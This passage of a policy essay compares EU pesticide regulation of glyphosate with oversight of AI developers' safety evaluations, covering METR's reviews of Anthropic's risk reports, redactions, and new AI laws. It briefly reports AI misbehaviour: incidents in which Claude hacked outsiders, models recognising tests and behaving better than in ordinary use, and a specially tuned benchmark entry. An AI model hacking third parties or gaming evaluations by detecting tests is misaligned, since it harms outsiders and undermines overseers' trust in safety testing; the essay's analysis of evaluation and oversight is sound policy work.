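EFSA's defence assumes that its experts had the original studies, but for some other pesticides they did not. Stockholm researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén searched the EU files for 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had submitted to EPA. In these studies, researchers give a pesticide to pregnant animals and examine the offspring for harm to the developing brain and nervous system. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (2023), Mie and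 Rudén reported that companies had not given nine of the 35 studies to EU authorities. They judged that seven of the nine had affected, or could have affected, a regulatory decision.

One of the nine concerned glyphosate-trimesium, a form of glyphosate that Syngenta used to sell. Trimesium has toxic effects of its own, so the result may not apply to the glyphosate in Roundup.

Companies including Bayer and Syngenta replied that they had met the EU's requirements at the time. They had run the tests for the American regulator, and the EU did not routinely ask for them. Mie and Rudén answered that EU law also obliges applicants to submit any information on potentially harmful effects, whether or not the test is on the standard list. That obligation would have little effect if a company could treat an unfavourable result as irrelevant because nobody had asked for the test.

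The method can only find studies that some other regulator has received, so it would miss any study that a company withheld from every regulator. Nine in 35 is therefore not an estimate of how often companies withhold studies in general.

### The EU's transparency rules

The EU has responded mainly by making more of the evidence public. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled against EFSA in two cases about access to unpublished glyphosate studies. In one, Anthony Tweedale had asked for two toxicity studies that assessors used to set the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can safely consume every day over a lifetime. In the other, four members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods and discussion sections of the cancer studies. EFSA had refused both requests in order to protect the commercial interests of the studies' owners.

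The court annulled both refusals. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure when information relates to emissions into the environment, and using a weedkiller releases it into the environment. The court held that the public is entitled to know both the amount of those emissions and their effects, including the results of toxicity studies.

The rulings help people who know what to ask for. Three months later, the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, following the Commission's promise of new rules in response to a petition against glyphosate with more than a million signatures. Since 27 March 2021, the regulation has required EFSA to publish the studies and data in an application without waiting for a request, apart from details it accepts as confidential. Companies must notify EFSA of each study they commission to support an application, including its title, scope, laboratory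 and dates, and laboratories in the EU must do the same. If a notified study is missing from the application without a good reason, EFSA can treat the application as invalid. This makes it much harder for companies to run several tests and submit only the favourable ones.

Publication makes copying easier to find, because anyone can compare the dossier with the regulator's report. It also lets outsiders recalculate the tumour statistics, which BfR at first failed to do. But it does not require the regulator to do its own analysis or to mark which judgments it took from the applicant.

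The notification rule has other gaps. It does not cover studies that companies commissioned before it took effect, and they had filed the dossier for the 2023 glyphosate renewal by then. It applies to studies meant to support an EU application, so a test run only for EPA could still go unrecorded, although the older duty to submit information on harmful effects remains. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify only where an international agreement provides for it.

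Neither rule would have exposed who drafted the 2000 review. The review disclosed that Monsanto had supplied the studies, and a register of tests does not record who drafted a journal article. In exceptional disputes, the new law allows the Commission to have EFSA commission studies to verify evidence. Otherwise, companies still pay for the tests and choose the laboratories.

### The Supreme Court ruling and access to company documents

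The emails about authorship came out through American court cases, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court blocked the main kind of lawsuit Roundup users had been bringing. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result by seven to two. Federal law requires Monsanto to use the label EPA approved, which had no cancer warning. The same law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the majority held that a state jury's award for a missing warning is such a requirement. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that federal law itself bans the sale of a pesticide without the necessary warnings, so Missouri's rule added nothing to it. The Court did not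 decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or who wrote the reviews.

The justices also disagreed about how regulators learn of new dangers. Jackson wrote that lawsuits can have an "information-forcing effect". The majority thought EPA had enough tools of its own. Manufacturers must report new facts about harmful effects or face civil and criminal penalties, EPA can demand more data, and anyone can petition it to review a product.

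Those tools are useful for finding missing toxicity data, but an email about who drafted a review is not obviously a fact about harmful effects. EPA would also have had to suspect something before it could ask. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that EPA's standards for submitted studies do not require independent authorship or disclosure of conflicts of interest. They are probably right that nobody would have learned how the 2000 review was written without the lawsuits. But lawsuits are a slow safeguard. The emails surfaced 17 years after the review appeared, and lawyers trying to win a case chose which ones to publicise.

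The ruling leaves some claims open. According to DW, most of the remaining suits also accuse the company of negligence, misleading marketing or selling a defective product. A marketing claim could still bring out documents like those that exposed the ghostwriting. However, Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026) reported that Bayer has argued the ruling also bars claims of defective design. Bayer won the first trial of such claims on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026).

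On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion, covering people who are already ill and those diagnosed in future years (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). The decision could still be appealed. Fewer trials will probably mean fewer new documents about glyphosate, but the most important ones may already be public after a decade of litigation.

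The ruling will probably matter more for the next pesticide, because its users will find it harder to bring a first case and so to reach discovery. The law firm Dechert expects the same reasoning to help makers of non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because federal law also restricts what states can require on those products' labels.

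## What carries over to regulators who rely on AI developers' evaluations

BfR was wrong to present the applicant's judgments on published studies as its own, but not to use Monsanto's data. An AI regulator would repeat that fault if it published a developer's interpretation of a safety test as an official finding. It could avoid this and still use the developer's test results by interpreting them itself.

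AI regulators have had little opportunity to make this mistake because AI law has no real equivalent of the RAR. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three US state laws on advanced models require a public body to write and publish its own assessment of a new model. The nearest equivalent is the developer's safety report. Readers know that it contains the developer's judgment, but they may have no official assessment to compare it with.

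The glyphosate case is useful to a regulator because the failure was partly the regulator's own. Critics of the AI industry usually compare it with tobacco or fossil fuels, as Hiscott (2025) does in *Smokescreen*, but those cases are less useful to a regulator because they are mainly about companies that exploited doubt about the harm their products did.

### Who should test the models

The argument for outside testing is that a developer chooses the tests, decides which results to report, and earns money if the model looks safe enough to release. Hiscott cites studies of other industries in which company-funded research tended to reach conclusions that suited the company. She wants research institutes independent of the industry. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress that would license outside organisations to judge whether developers'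 safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

Hiscott also cites reports that Meta entered a specially tuned model in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and released a different version to the public. The score was real, but users could not get the model that was tested. Meta said the entry was an experimental version tuned for chat, and its launch announcement had also mentioned this.

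Others accept that developers have a conflict of interest but think they must still supply most of the evidence. Developers have the unreleased models, the training records and the logs of internal use, along with money and skilled staff. On this view, the law should focus on what developers disclose and who can check it.

A gap in Anthropic's safeguards supports this argument. Anthropic uses filters to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider testing the public product would probably have found the filters working. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report.

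But developers supply interpretations along with facts. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals (goals Claude's developers did not intend), had caused incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the matter could have been handled better. A legislator could have used the facts in the letter without accepting the explanation.

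*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that AI developers and outside evaluators should publish far more of their evidence, so that readers can form their own view without relying on an evaluator's judgment. That would also make it easier to spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies. Ajeya Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

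### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outside reader can find weaknesses in a developer's safety evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found in May that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

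METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed with Anthropic because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside a second one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see both the problem and the expected correction.

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

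METR responded on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

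The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that adopted only the words "the risk is low" would miss both this and the fact that METR's reason for agreeing becomes weaker as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its evidence without the underlying data. They called the review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and says none altered its conclusions.

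Anthropic has since given METR more access. In October it began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

More access for METR has not always meant more evidence for the public. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

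Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it is also a safety reason if the race between developers is dangerous. But readers still cannot check an important judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The emissions rule that defeated EFSA's refusals to release glyphosate studies would not help someone requesting an AI developer's research records.

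METR (2026) disclosed how it shared the writing of another evaluation, a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's safety document for the model. The Monsanto employee had proposed the reverse, with the company writing and outside experts editing and signing. METR also disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that it had ten business days of access for testing, but readers cannot tell from the disclosure what Anthropic changed.

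Disclosure does not make METR independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticisms suggest that it doesn't just approve whatever Anthropic sends, but they don't show what it would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access. Only a legal right of access would remove that threat.

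### Where the pesticide comparison breaks down

A stronger objection to the comparison is that pesticide regulators have an established science of testing and AI regulators do not. Toxicologists have official test guidelines, GLP and guidance on statistics, so when BfR went back to the mouse studies, it could apply a standard trend test to the tumour counts. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and she thinks developers' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

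METR could find the missing survey answer by counting, but it had no standard calculation to settle whether Claude was misaligned. A rule requiring outside organisations to "verify" a developer's safety claims could give those claims more authority than the methods justify.

AI models also change much faster than pesticides. The EU's current approval of glyphosate lasts ten years. Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July. METR reviewed the report's misalignment section more than three months after that date and its research section in November. By then METR had tested Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator that spent as long assessing each model as the EU spent on glyphosate would often be assessing a model the developer had already replaced.

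Another difference is that a model, unlike a rat in a toxicology study, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's August report listed among its limitations that this test awareness might be more common than the company believed. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment results in March. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, an independent laboratory that repeats the test may get the same misleading result.

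Developers try to get around this problem by using several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, which stress-test a model's alignment. Most monitoring records are inside the company, so this problem strengthens the case for giving outside reviewers access to them, which would do more than paying another laboratory to repeat the published tests.

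These differences limit what a regulator can learn from pesticide testing methods, but they make it more important to say who made each judgment. Anyone with the mouse data can recalculate the trend. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it. When evidence has several plausible interpretations, a regulator needs to say whether it chose one itself or took the developer's.

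### What the laws require

As of December 2026, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who writes the evidence | Who sees it | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | EU AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
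| California SB 53 | Developer | Public, and the state emergency office for some risk summaries | No independent audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Public and a new state office | No independent audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, then an auditor from 2028 | State agencies and the public, who get a redacted audit report | Independent auditor every year from 2028 |

The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to send the AI Office, part of the Commission, a report on each model and to bring in qualified outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to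 one already shown to be safe, or if they search for evaluators and cannot find any. If it has enough staff, the AI Office can also reach its own judgment by evaluating a model itself or appointing experts to do so.

California relies more on publication. Large developers must report on new models before releasing them and publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

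New York's new office will be part of its Department of Financial Services and will receive developers' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and incident reports, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also make rules. Those rules may matter as much as the law itself, since they could determine how much detail the office gets.

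Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duty to publish safety frameworks starts the same year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

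The auditors will assess whether a developer has complied with the law, but not necessarily whether its model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework relied on poor tests. GLP inspections have the same weakness. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports.

Congress could also override the state laws before the first audit. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better too.

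### Comparing judgments instead of wording

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found BfR's copying because the words matched. An official could now ask a language model to rewrite a developer's report, and text-matching software would probably find few matches. The official would still have adopted the developer's judgments, so anyone looking for this kind of copying should compare judgments instead of wording.

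In *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025) asked whether regulators apply different standards to evidence of harm and evidence of safety. According to the campaign site GMWatch, they found that BfR treated the data on DNA damage unevenly, in much the same way as Monsanto had. This similarity would have been detectable even if BfR had reworded its chapter.

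The 58 grades that BfR shared with the applicant show how such a comparison could work. Suppose two competent people grading separately would agree on any given study 90% of the time, regardless of whether they agreed on the others. On average, they would disagree on about six of the 58 studies, and the chance that they would agree on all of them is 0.9^58, or about 0.2%.

The 90% agreement rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 95% agreement, the chance of 58 matches rises to about 5%, and at 99% it is about 56%. A regulator could measure the real rate by asking two officials to grade a sample of studies without seeing each other's grades or the developer's.

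Grades in real cases are also correlated. If both graders mark down every study that lacks GLP, one shared rule decides many grades. If the 58 grades came from only ten separate decisions, graders who agreed on each decision 90% of the time would match on all 58 about 35% of the time. Easy cases also make complete agreement more likely. If 40 of the studies were so clearly good or bad that anyone would grade them the same way, and the graders agreed 90% of the time on each of the other 18, they would match on all 58 about 15% of the time.

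The 0.2% figure is the chance of complete agreement if the graders worked independently and the other assumptions hold, not the probability that BfR graded the studies independently. A low figure is a good reason to ask the regulator for its working notes, but it would not prove copying. Matching reasons are better evidence of copying than matching grades, because two people can reject a study for different reasons, and a careful reader can recognise the same reason even when it is reworded.

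Comparing only the overall verdicts on an AI system would show very little about whether a reviewer had judged the evidence independently. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in May, October and November. If independent reviewers agreed with a developer 90% of the time, they would still agree three times in a row about 73% of the time. The evidence that METR made its own judgments is in details such as its objections to the survey and its lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

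A regulator could therefore divide a developer's safety report into separate claims and have its staff grade the evidence for each before they read the developer's conclusion. It could then publish both sets of grades, as UBA did for the environmental studies. This takes time, and GMWatch lists a lack of time and resources among the possible reasons that officials reproduce companies' assessments. Grading only a sample of claims would take less time, but the regulator would not learn much from a small sample. If honest graders normally agree on 90% of claims, they would agree on all 20 claims in a sample of independent claims about 12% of the time.
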